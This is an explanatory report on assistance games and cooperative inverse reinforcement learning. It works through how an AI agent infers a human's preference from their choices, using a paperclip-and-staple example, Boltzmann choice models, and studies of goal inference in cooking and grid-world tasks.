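# Learning a human's preference from their choices in a shared task

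## The shared task and what the agent does not know

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a human and an AI agent working on the same task, in which the human knows which outcome they want and the agent does not. The agent, a robot or a piece of software, infers this preference from the human's choices and acts on that inference during the task. The model comes from research on value alignment, the problem of building machines whose actions further what people want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out the model in the form that most later work follows and illustrated it with a task small enough to solve by hand.

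The task is to make office supplies. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The agent sees this choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, which ends the game. All the items belong to the human, who values a paperclip at θ (theta) and a staple at 1 − θ. The preference parameter θ lies between 0 and 1, and only the human knows its value. If θ = 0.7, for instance, 90 paperclips are worth 63 points and 90 staples are worth 27.

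| Option | Worth at θ = 0.2 | Worth at θ = 0.5 | Worth at θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 2 paperclips | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Human: 2 staples | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Human: 1 of each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent: 90 paperclips | 18 | 45 | 63 |
| Agent: 90 staples | 72 | 45 | 27 |
| Agent: 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The mixed batch is worth 50 points at any θ, because a paperclip and a staple together are always worth 1. It is the agent's best option only when the human is close to indifferent, with θ between 4/9 and 5/9. Otherwise, the agent should make only the item the human prefers. At θ = 0.7, making only the wrong item loses 36 points, while the human's own choice of items can change the total by at most 0.8 points. Nearly all of the value therefore depends on the agent, which doesn't know θ. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*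 (2021), gives the joint totals for an agent that follows the human's lead as 92 of one item and none of the other, or 51 of each.

### The parts of the game

To turn a task like this into a game, a modeller has to specify what situations can occur, what each player can do in them, how actions change the situation, how good the results are, and the probabilities that both players start from. If the task runs over many rounds, the modeller also has to specify how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. Computer scientists call the situation at a given moment the state. The symbols below are those of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

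| Part | Symbol | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| States | S | The paperclips and staples the human owns, and the round number |
| Human's actions | AH | (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2), paperclips first |
| Agent's actions | AR | (90, 0), (50, 50) or (0, 90) |
| Transitions | T | New items join the human's stock, and the next round begins |
| Possible preferences | Θ | Every number from 0 to 1 |
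| Shared reward | R(s, aH, aR; θ) | θ × paperclips made + (1 − θ) × staples made |
| Prior | P0 | An empty stock, and every θ equally likely |
| Discount | γ | In effect 1: both rounds count in full |

Play begins with a draw of the starting state and θ from the prior. In each round t, the human picks an action aH and the agent picks an action aR, both receive the same reward, and T gives the probabilities of the next state. Both players try to maximize the expected value of the discounted sum Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aHₜ, aRₜ; θ). The semicolon separates the arguments that change during play from θ, which stays fixed.

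In the general definition, both players act in every round. The office-supplies game makes them take turns by ignoring the agent's action in the first round and the human's action in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an apprenticeship, with a learning phase followed by a deployment phase in which the agent works alone. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human moves first in every round and the agent responds after seeing the move. This order suits tasks in which the two keep building on each other's work.

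θ can also be something other than a single number. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) allows it to be any information that encodes the goal, and suggests that in a programming task it could be the set of tests the finished code should pass. For Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, it is the shape a human wants to build out of blocks.

### What each player sees

Both players know the prior and see the state and each other's actions. The only private information is θ, which the human knows and the agent does not. So if the human knows how the agent interprets their choices, they can work out what the agent has probably concluded so far.

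The agent never sees the reward. In the 2016 definition, both players "receive" a reward in every round, but this means only that the reward counts towards their common total. The agent's decisions can depend on past states and actions, but it does not observe rewards. In the office-supplies game, two paperclips are worth 2θ. If the human made two and the agent saw the reward of 1.4, it would know that θ is 0.7 and have nothing left to infer.

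*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a later version in which the same pair plays many rounds and the agent does see the reward at the end of each one. But the human's preference may change between rounds, so from a reward of 1.4 the agent could learn what θ was in that round but not what it will be in the next. The agent still has to choose its next action based only on the human's next move.

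### Policies, beliefs and best responses

A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, given everything a player has observed. In the office-supplies game, the human's policy assigns one of three options to each possible θ. One policy is to make two paperclips when θ is above 0.5, two staples when it is below 0.5, and one of each when it is exactly 0.5. A human who follows this policy chooses as if alone, taking the option with the best immediate result and ignoring what the agent will learn from the choice. The agent's policy assigns one of three batches to each of the three things it might see the human make, so it has 27 possible policies if it does not randomise.

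The agent's belief is its probability distribution over θ. Before the human moves, this distribution is uniform from 0 to 1. If the human then chooses two paperclips, it shifts towards the upper half of that range.

A best response is the policy that earns the most against a fixed policy of the other player. If the human chooses as if alone, the agent's best response is to copy the human's choice on a larger scale: 90 paperclips after two paperclips, 90 staples after two staples, and 50 of each after one of each. This rule is a best response only to that human. It would be useless with someone who picked at random, because the choice would carry no information about θ.

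When the human's policy is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which a single actor cannot see the whole state and has to rely on clues. Here, θ is the hidden part of the state and the human's choice is the clue.

The problem is harder when the human's policy must also be found, because two actors with different information then need policies that work together. The known algorithms for the general case need computing time that grows doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier to solve than the general case. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see and tells each player in advance how to act on their private information. The only private information is θ, so the coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden states are pairs of a world state and a value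 of θ. The agent can therefore act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ, without remembering the history of play.

The proof concerns the best the pair could do if they agreed on their policies before the human learned θ. People make no such agreement with a machine, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how two independent players would arrive at compatible policies.

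### Watching, working alongside, and being scored

The older way to infer a preference from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In a 2021 interview with Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described it as the opposite of planning. It starts from observed actions and looks for the reward function they maximise, whereas a planner starts from a reward function and produces actions. The method assumes that the human acts alone and does as well as they can, or nearly so. Even then, more than one reward function usually fits the actions. For example, a human who works alone and makes two paperclips could have any θ above 0.5. Some early algorithms used a rule of thumb to choose one reward function, while Bayesian versions start from a prior and weigh the candidates against each other.

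In an assistance game, the human's choice both produces something and informs an agent that is about to act in the same world. Inverse reinforcement learning is a special case of this model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that, in an apprenticeship, if the human chooses as if alone, the agent's best response is to run inverse reinforcement learning on the choice and then act on the result. This does not show whether people actually choose that way when an agent is learning from them.

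An agent that has only a reward signal acts and then receives a score from outside. People have a similar outside role in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method for training chat assistants. They judge the system's answers, and the developer fits a reward function to those judgements and trains the system to maximise it. In an assistance game, by contrast, the human also acts in the agent's environment, as Laidlaw and colleagues stress.

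### Serving a preference without adopting it

An agent that has watched a human and correctly inferred their reward function should not simply maximise that function as if it were its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person whose morning behaviour shows that they want coffee. A robot can learn this by watching, but a robot that wants coffee for itself is no use to the person. In a fuller version that Hadfield-Menell gave Filan, a robot that naively copies the morning routine washes its own face and then tries to drink the coffee. A helpful robot would have the coffee ready while the person is still washing.

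The fix is to give the agent a fixed objective, maximising the human's reward, and let only its belief about that reward change as it learns. The office-supplies game already does this, because its state counts the paperclips the human owns, so the agent gains nothing by wanting paperclips for itself. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he considers this a minor correction, and that the bigger problem with inverse reinforcement learning is its assumption that the human does not know the robot is watching.

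The shared reward also distinguishes an assistance game from its nearest relative in economics, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer (the principal) has to design incentives for an employee (the agent) who has their own desires. In an assistance game the agent has no desires of its own, so if both players play well, anything that goes wrong does so because one of them lacks information. The model assumes this about the agent, and the assumption is not evidence about any trained system. A machine whose training has left it with some other aim is not playing an assistance game, however closely it watches the human.

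### Where the model came from

An early version is *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2006), in which Fern, Natarajan and colleagues treated a person's goal as the hidden part of a POMDP. They tested their assistant with twelve people in two game-like settings, one of them a kitchen where it helped prepare meals, and found that it significantly reduced the participants' effort. Their longer journal article of the same name (2014) calls the model a hidden-goal Markov decision process. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the human does, but not the goal, which might be the dish someone is cooking or the folder they are trying to reach on a computer. The human follows a fixed policy, which "need not be optimal in any sense".

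Researchers concerned with advanced AI had a different reason to study the question. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a participant's account, describes a naive plan that people discussed at the time: take a very large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, use inverse reinforcement learning to recover a reward function that represents human values, and train an AI to maximise it. The 2016 paper was partly a response to the problems people saw in this plan.

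Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model treated the human as part of the environment, for the assistant to predict. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mainly changed this by making the human a player, who can take the agent's response into account and has a reason to teach. They called their model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. "Assistance game" became the usual name later, and Laidlaw and colleagues credit both groups with the idea.

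Hadfield-Menell described CIRL to Filan as the simplest base case, with one human whose preference is set before play begins and never changes. But in informal trials before the 2006 study by Fern and colleagues, people who chose their own goals changed them halfway through, so the researchers assigned goals to the participants in the study.

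## From one observed choice to a belief about the preference

An agent that sees the human make two paperclips has to infer θ from that choice. It needs the options it believes the human was choosing among (the option set) and an assumption about how likely the human is to pick each one at a given θ (the choice model). It then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the values of θ that made the observed choice likely and less to the others.

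### The update, step by step

The calculation is easiest to follow if θ can take only two values, 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent starts out thinking them equally likely. All the worked numbers for this game were calculated for this report.

The agent first lists the option set: two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. It then works out what each option is worth under each θ. Next, it turns these values into probabilities with a formula in which better options are more likely but never certain:

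P(a | θ) = exp(β × value of a under θ) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over the whole option set

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent expects the human to pick the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and at a very high β the human almost always picks the best one. With β = 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

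| Human's choice | Value if θ = 0.8 | Probability if θ = 0.8 | Value if θ = 0.2 | Probability if θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.6 | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| One of each | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Two staples | 0.4 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 0.54 |

The last step is to apply Bayes' rule. The human makes two paperclips, so the agent multiplies its starting belief in each θ by the probability in the first row. This gives 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.27 for θ = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 for θ = 0.2. The agent then divides each product by their sum, 0.35, so that its beliefs add up to 1. Its belief in θ = 0.8 is now about 0.77.

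In this example, the sum at the bottom of the formula is the same for both values of θ, so it cancels out. Seeing two paperclips multiplies the odds of θ = 0.8 against θ = 0.2 by exp(1.6β) ÷ exp(0.4β), which is exp(1.2β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | Belief in θ = 0.8 after one choice of two paperclips | After a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.27 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 3.32 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
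| 5 | 403 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |

The same observation can thus make the agent nearly certain or barely change its belief, depending on β, which the designer usually picks. To reach a belief of 0.95, the agent must see the human choose two paperclips three times at β = 1 and thirteen times at β = 0.2. A choice of two staples would cancel one choice of two paperclips. A choice of one of each would leave the belief unchanged, because it is equally likely under both values of θ.

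In the original game θ can be any number from 0 to 1, but the procedure is the same. At β = 1, seeing the human choose two paperclips once moves the average of the agent's belief from 0.5 to about 0.65. If the agent assumed that the human always picks the best option, the average would move to 0.75.

### Where the formula comes from

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, note that psychologists and economists also use this formula, and that people who follow it are called Boltzmann-rational. They derive it by assuming that the agent knows only the average amount by which the human's choices fall short of the best option. The exponential formula is the choice model that adds the least information beyond that average, and a larger shortfall means a lower β.

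A different derivation starts from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this principle, someone's relative chances of picking one option over another should not depend on what else is on offer. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) uses a stronger version, in which the ratio of the two chances depends only on the difference between the two options' values.

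The office-supplies game shows why this leads to an exponential. At θ = 0.8, two paperclips are worth 0.6 more than one of each, which is worth 0.6 more than two staples. If a gap of 0.6 makes the better option k times as likely, then two paperclips, which are worth 1.2 more than two staples, must be k × k times as likely. Adding gaps must therefore multiply the likelihood ratios, and the only rules that do this while making better options more likely are exponentials. The argument applies only when there are at least three options, so it does not determine the formula for a choice between two.

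Neither derivation is evidence that people choose this way. Luce wanted to describe human choice, but Pitis offers the principle as a rule for how an artificial system should choose.

Pitis also describes where the principle fails. Suppose a language model picks among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The formula gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the one distinct answer 9%. The same distortion can affect an agent's inferences if, for example, it counts ten slightly different ways of bending two paperclips as separate options and lists the other two options once each. At β = 1, seeing the person make one of each would then lower the agent's belief in θ = 0.8 from 0.5 to 0.30, because it would expect someone who likes paperclips to have picked one of the ten. The nested logit model, a standard fix from economics, groups near-duplicates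 and models the choice between groups separately from the choice within a group.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that most methods treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the human's choices. The formula also describes someone who knows what they want but chooses imperfectly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) distinguishes this person from someone who is still finding out what they want, whom the formula does not model.

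### What a choice cannot reveal

A human who always picks the best option makes two paperclips whether θ is 0.51 or 0.99, so an agent that expects perfect choices learns nothing more from seeing the same choice repeated. Jeon and colleagues show that when β is very high, a choice amounts to a set of inequalities in which the chosen option is worth at least as much as each of the others.

The range of θ that the inequalities allow depends on the human's policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each item when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when θ is above 2/3. If this human makes two staples, the agent should spread its belief evenly between 0 and 1/3, a narrower range than it could infer from a human who chooses as if alone.

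A noisy chooser reveals more over time, because mistakes are more common when the options are close in value. At β = 1, the human makes two paperclips about 34% of the time if θ is 0.51 and 66% of the time if it is 0.99. An agent that sees many choices can tell these two values of θ apart by how often the human picks the other options.

Even a single choice gives some of this information if β is neither too low nor too high. Seeing two paperclips multiplies the odds that the preference is 0.99 rather than 0.51 by 1.9 at β = 1, by 2.7 at β = 5 and by only 1.15 at β = 100. At β = 0 the choice is random and gives no information, and at a very high β people with either preference make the same choice.

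Strength of preference matters when the agent must weigh a gain against a risk. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky one with an equal chance of winning a prize or losing 10. Someone who compares the outcomes without error ranks winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing, whether the prize is 1 or 1,000. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10, and the agent can't tell from the ranking whether it is.

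Pitis shows that choice frequencies determine only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, so the agent cannot learn the two separately from choices alone. In the office-supplies game, a human with a clear preference who chooses carelessly (θ = 0.75, β = 1) picks each option exactly as often as one with a slight preference who chooses carefully (θ = 0.55, β = 5). The agent should make 90 paperclips for the first and 50 of each for the second, but it cannot tell which human it is working with, however many choices it observes, unless it learns β from another source.

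Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study what remains unknown even with unlimited data. They group all the reward functions that would produce the same data and ask whether the differences within a group affect the task. An agent that has narrowed θ to between 0.6 and 0.99 can stop there, because 90 paperclips is the best batch throughout that range. If θ could also be 0.51, the agent still has something to learn, because 50 of each would be better at that value.

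In tasks with many steps, different rewards can produce the same behaviour in more ways. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a Boltzmann-rational human with a known β behaves identically under two reward functions only if the functions differ by one or both of two changes. The first is potential shaping, which in its simplest form adds a bonus for entering a situation and subtracts it on leaving. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. A perfect chooser's behaviour reveals less about the reward, because it is the same for any two reward functions with the same best actions.

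Similarly, comparisons between whole courses of action may not determine the reward function. But *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that noisy comparisons do determine the best policy if the data is unlimited and the human can see everything that happens.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

People also reveal preferences by pushing a robot's arm away, giving it an instruction or switching it off. Jeon and colleagues argue that the agent can treat all of these as choices from an option set and apply the same formula and update. The option set is sometimes explicit, as when the agent shows the human two routes and asks which is better, but often it is implicit and the agent has to work out what else the human could have done.

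The reward depends on what the agent does, so the agent cannot directly score an option such as a sentence or the press of a button. Jeon and colleagues therefore add a "grounding", which translates each option into one or more courses of action that the agent can score.

| What the human does | Option set | What the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two routes | The two routes | The routes themselves |
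| Demonstrates a task | Every way they could have done it | Those ways of doing it |
| Pushes the agent's arm | Every push they could have given | The agent's planned movement, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switches the agent off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot or carrying on as planned |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction they might have given | All the routes that fit the words |
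| Rewards or punishes the agent | Reward or punishment | What the agent did or what the human expected it to do |

An agent that only stops when the human switches it off learns nothing for next time. If it also considers that the human could have left it running, it can infer that continuing would have been worse than stopping, and avoid the same plan in future.

Instructions work in a similar way. If the human says "Do not go into the water", an agent that stands still has obeyed. But someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so, and the agent can take this into account because "stay where you are" is also in the option set.

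Some kinds of feedback reveal more than others. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal near a rug, where the unknowns are how much the human cares about the rug, about dirt and about the goal. If the human compares two routes to the goal and chooses the one around the rug over the one across it, the robot can rule out the possibility that the human wants it on the rug. The comparison doesn't show whether the goal is good, because both routes end there. A demonstration of the route around the rug also rules out the possibility that the goal is bad, since the human could have gone somewhere else.

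To combine several pieces of feedback, the agent multiplies their probabilities, as it did for two choices of paperclips. This assumes that, given θ, one piece of feedback does not affect the next. Each kind of feedback can have its own β. The agent can also choose which kind to ask for. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful once the agent had a rough idea of the reward. The human's choice of feedback can also be informative. For example, switching the robot off instead of correcting it suggests that a correction would not have been enough.

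The account is mainly a way of building choice models, and Jeon and colleagues do not expect it to cover every kind of feedback. They had to modify some earlier methods to fit it, including one that infers preferences from the state of a room, such as a carpet that nobody has walked on. An implicit option set is also a guess, and a wrong guess can lead the agent to the wrong conclusion.

### Goals that share their first steps

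Many tasks consist of a long series of actions, most of which have no value by themselves. Boiling water, for example, is useful only because of what comes after it. The agent therefore scores each action by the total reward the human could get by taking it and then continuing as well as possible.

Suppose the human wants pasta with either red or white sauce, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. Boiling the water and adding the pasta are equally good steps towards both dishes, so each multiplies the odds by 1, and the agent's belief in red sauce stays at 0.5 however many such steps it watches. The human then chooses between a tomato and the cream. If the right ingredient is worth one point more than the wrong one and β = 1, seeing the human choose the tomato raises the belief in red sauce to 0.73.

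Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured how long an agent's guesses remain unsettled in simulated cooking. A simulated human took turns with a robot while making one of 30 recipes, including pastas, stews, salads and smoothies, which took 9 to 31 steps. The human started by stating two loose preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and each of the 967 runs used a different pair.

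In the main test, the robot did not have the list of recipes. A version that ignored the stated preferences and used only the human's actions first guessed the right recipe 23% of the way through, on average. But it still made wrong guesses until 77% of the way through, so the early correct guesses were often lucky or did not last.

Part of that delay may come from that version's use of a language model to judge which actions were likely to come next. Another test suggests that overlap between recipes also matters. Ghose and colleagues gave a robot the stated preferences, the full list of recipes, many ways of making each one, and a classifier trained on 300,000 sequences of actions. Its last wrong guess still came 58% of the way through. When the robot could ask questions, it asked an average of 1.2 per run and made its last wrong guess 9% of the way through.

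### Goals that nobody has listed

Bayes' rule can only shift belief among possibilities the agent has already considered. This is a problem in a kitchen, where the same ingredients can make more dishes than anyone could list. Ghose and colleagues' own method, BALI, uses a language model to propose goals during the task. After each action, the model suggests dishes that fit what the human has said and done, scores them, and drops those that no longer fit. The robot then plans a few steps ahead towards the likely dishes. It asks a question when its uncertainty outweighs the penalty for interrupting, which is high just after a question and then falls.

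The table compares BALI with two alternatives when the robot has no list of recipes. GOOD is an earlier method that infers goals from dialogue alone. The extra steps are robot actions that the recipe did not need.

| Method | Steps at which its top guess was right | First right guess | Last wrong guess | Extra steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 49.8% | 23% | 77% | 11.8 |
| GOOD | 56.7% | 24% | 60% | 13.4 |
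| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 20% | 60% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, larger language model | 78.9% | within 10% | within 6–7% | 3.1 |

Without asking questions, BALI was barely better than GOOD at naming the dish. But the right dish was among its top three guesses 98% of the time, compared with 90% for GOOD, and it took far fewer unnecessary steps. Most of the improvement in naming the dish came from asking roughly two questions per run.

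The timings in the last row are hard to reconcile with the accuracy. A robot that made no wrong guesses after the first 7% of a run would be right at least 93% of the time, not 79%. The averages may leave out some runs, but as reported they are weak evidence about how quickly a robot can learn the preference by asking questions.

The simulated humans also made no mistakes and never changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues ran only three trials with real people, all members of their research group, who had to say each action aloud. The robot needed 12 to 14 seconds to process each step.

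### Working out what an unclear request means

Language models can also use a person's movements to interpret what they say. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) tested this in *Theory of Mind in Action*, using a grid world where a simulated human wants one of several gems and coloured doors block the way. The human moves, then asks for help, and the agent has to work out which gem they want and fetch the right keys. In one scenario, the human stops next to a red door and asks for the red key. The gem they seem to be heading for is also behind a yellow door, so a helpful agent brings both keys.

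The test had 20 scenarios. The request was clear in eight, incomplete in six, and ambiguous in the other six. Saad and colleagues gave three language models two prompts. The shorter prompt explained the game and walked through two problems, and the longer one gave seven worked examples with reasoning. They also asked 52 students to play the agent in ten scenarios each, with the same information as in the shorter prompt.

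| Agent | Identified the human's goal, shorter prompt | Identified the human's goal, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |
| Students | 80% | – |

Saad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed comparably to people when given the longer prompt, which the students did not see. When GPT-4o had nearly the same information as the students, it identified the goal much less often than they did, and the difference was statistically significant. The longer prompt included both worked examples and an instruction to infer the gem from the human's movements, so the examples may not explain all of the improvement.

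There were only 20 scenarios, so each one is worth five percentage points. The improvement from the longer prompt was statistically significant for GPT-4o but not for the other two models. All three models are more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The students did worst in a scenario with two red keys, one within reach and one locked behind a blue door. The human asked for "the red key" while walking towards a blue key. This suggested that the human would open the blue door themselves and wanted the agent to bring the red key that was already within reach. Only 56% of the students identified the human's goal, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both did so with the longer prompt.

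Saad and colleagues scored one answer per scenario and did not measure the models' confidence. Their results therefore show how often a model guessed the right gem, but not whether its confidence was lower when its guess was more likely to be wrong.

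## Acting on an uncertain belief while the work goes on

While the task continues, an agent with a belief about θ can act on it at once, wait for the human's next choice, or steer the work so that the next choice reveals more about θ. The decision is simplest on the task's last move, because the agent can't use anything it learns afterwards.

### The last move

On the last move of the office-supplies game, the agent should take the mean of its belief about θ and make the batch that would be best if θ equaled that mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this rule for the deployment phase of an apprenticeship. It works here because the value of each batch is linear in θ. For example, ninety paperclips are worth 90θ, so their average value across the agent's belief is 90 times the mean θ.

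The agent can therefore apply the thresholds for a known θ to the mean of its belief about θ. It should make 90 paperclips if the mean is above 5/9 (about 0.56), 90 staples if it is below 4/9 (about 0.44), and 50 of each if it is in between. For example, if the agent believes θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1/3, the mean is 1/6, so it should make 90 staples, which are worth 75 points on average.

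These thresholds determine how much evidence the agent needs. Suppose again that θ is either 0.8 or 0.2 and that β = 0.2, so each choice is weak evidence. The human makes two paperclips, then makes two more.

| Observed so far | Belief in θ = 0.8 | Mean θ | 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 90 staples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Two paperclips, once | 0.56 | 0.54 | 48.2 | 50 | 41.8 |
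| Two paperclips, twice | 0.62 | 0.57 | 51.4 | 50 | 38.6 |

After one choice, the mixed batch is still the best option. The second choice moves the mean past 5/9, so the agent switches to 90 paperclips.

The agent makes the mixed batch here even though it knows that 90 of the item the human prefers would be better. That batch would give the human 72 points, whether θ is 0.8 or 0.2. But the agent isn't confident enough about which item the human prefers, and 90 of the wrong one would be worth only 18. It should make 90 of one item only when its belief in the value of θ that favors that item is above 0.59.

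Averaging θ can fail when the reward is not linear in θ. If the human wants a box at one end of a shelf and the agent doesn't know which end, the average position is the middle, which is wrong in both cases. In such tasks, the agent has to average each action's reward over the possible preferences instead.

The same example shows what an observation is worth. At β = 0.2, nothing the human chooses first can change the agent's batch, so observing that choice has no value if the agent must act straight afterwards. Once the human has made two paperclips, there is a 34% chance that they will do so again, which would improve the agent's expected result by 1.4 points. Any other second choice would leave the agent making 50 of each. Observing the second choice is therefore worth about half a point on average.

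### Planning for what the agent will learn

In a longer task, the agent's actions affect what the human does next, and so what the agent will learn. This makes the problem a POMDP, so the agent can't treat each move as if it were the last. To act optimally, it needs a plan for every belief it might hold. If the human and the agent each had three options per round, ten rounds would allow about 3.5 billion histories.

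Fern and colleagues studied how hard this planning is when the human follows a fixed policy and only their goal is hidden. They proved that deciding whether the agent can reach a given average reward is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable result. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and every known method for solving them can take exponentially long.

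The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance task. The human and the agent take turns setting switches. The hidden goal is one condition from a list, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 4 is off", and the pair succeeds only if the final settings meet it. The human sets their switches at random, so their moves reveal nothing about the condition. To be certain of success, the agent must find a way to meet every condition on the list, whatever the human does.

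Fern and colleagues point out that in realistic tasks, such as cooking or looking for a file, a person's first few actions usually reveal a lot about their goal, even if the assistant does nothing. They therefore looked for simple rules that work well when the human's behaviour is informative.

### A rule that limits wrong offers

Fern and colleagues got a guarantee by restricting the agent to offering help with one particular action before each of the human's turns. If that action suits the human's goal, the human accepts the help and the pair earns a point. Otherwise, the human does something else and loses nothing. Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete when the environment is unpredictable, but a short-sighted rule does nearly as well as the best policy.

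Under this rule, the agent keeps a list of the goals the human's actions have not ruled out. It offers whichever help suits goals with the highest total starting probability.

Each refusal removes at least half of the probability left on the list of goals. The goals that remain must fit the action the human took and not the one the agent offered. The agent offered the action that fit the largest share of the probability, so the goals ruled out were together at least as likely as those that remain. With 30 equally likely recipes, the human can therefore refuse at most four times, however long the task is.

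If some goals are more likely than others, the average number of refusals is no higher than the entropy of the agent's starting belief, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Thirty equally likely goals have an entropy of 4.9 bits, and a belief that favours a few of them has a lower entropy. No rule can do much better in every task. Fern and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must guess at every step, with even odds, which half of the remaining goals contains the right one, so any agent's average number of refusals is at least half the upper limit.

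The guarantee depends on the human recognising and accepting useful help, and on wrong help having no drawback. Opening the wrong door for someone may have none, but fetching the wrong ingredient means somebody has to put it back.

For tasks outside the restricted model, Fern and colleagues scored each possible action under each goal, then averaged the scores, weighting each goal by how likely the agent believed it to be. They tested versions of this method with people in two computer games and measured the savings against the fewest actions a human would need alone.

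In the first game, the human crossed a grid of rooms to collect wood, food or gold while the agent opened doors. Two versions of the agent saved 55% and 51% of the human's actions. An agent that knew the goal would have saved 78%, and one that opened doors at random would have saved 25%.

The second game was a kitchen with eight recipes, where the agent could take several actions in a row or hand the turn back. One version tended to wait until a single recipe was much more likely than the rest, and it saved 54% of the human's actions. The other acted sooner and saved 64%.

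Fern and colleagues also simulated players to test whether looking further ahead would help. In the game with doors, looking further ahead raised the savings from 54% to 62%, but it also raised the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen, the savings did not improve significantly. The simulation favoured planning, because the planner predicted the simulated players with the same policy that controlled them. Training a policy in advance is another way to avoid slow planning during the task.

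An agent can benefit from updating its belief as the work goes on, even without much planning. Fern and colleagues used records of 810 requests to open or save files in a system with 226 folders. The agent recommended three folders, and a simulated human either picked one or clicked through the folders manually. When the agent revised its recommendations after each click, the average number of clicks fell from 1.32 to 1.23.

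### Helping before the goal is certain

An agent can predict the human's goal first and help only once the prediction seems reliable. Reward learning similarly fits the reward before optimising it, though on a larger scale. But an agent that waits for a confident prediction misses chances to take steps that would help whatever the goal is.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, proposed that the agent should help with all the possible goals at once, in proportion to how likely they are. The method is called hindsight optimization, or QMDP, and Fern and colleagues used the same scoring idea. For each action a, the agent calculates:

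Expected remaining cost of a = the sum over all goals g of (belief in g × remaining cost if the agent takes a and the goal is g)

The agent then takes the action with the lowest total cost. To calculate the remaining cost for each goal, it assumes that it will know the goal from the next step onwards. This replaces one difficult problem under uncertainty with an easier problem for each goal.

The pasta example shows how the agent can help before it is sure. Suppose six steps remain, a useful step by the agent removes one, and a wrong ingredient adds one because somebody has to put it away. The red sauce needs basil, unlike the white sauce.

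| Agent's action | Steps left if red sauce | Steps left if white sauce | Average at 50% red | Average at 73% red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Boil the water | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fetch the basil | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5.5 |

Boiling the water is best at either belief. If the water is already boiling and the agent is 73% sure of red sauce, it should fetch the basil. An agent that needed to be 90% sure before acting would neither boil the water nor fetch the basil. The right level of confidence also depends on how many steps a mistake would add. If fetching the basil by mistake added three steps instead of one, the agent would have to be more than 75% sure.

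Javdani and colleagues applied the method to a robot arm that people moved with two joysticks. The robot had to infer whether the person was reaching for a canteen, a block or a cup. From the start, it added its own movement towards the likely objects. If the person pushed a joystick to the left, the robot considered the objects on the left more likely and shifted its movement that way.

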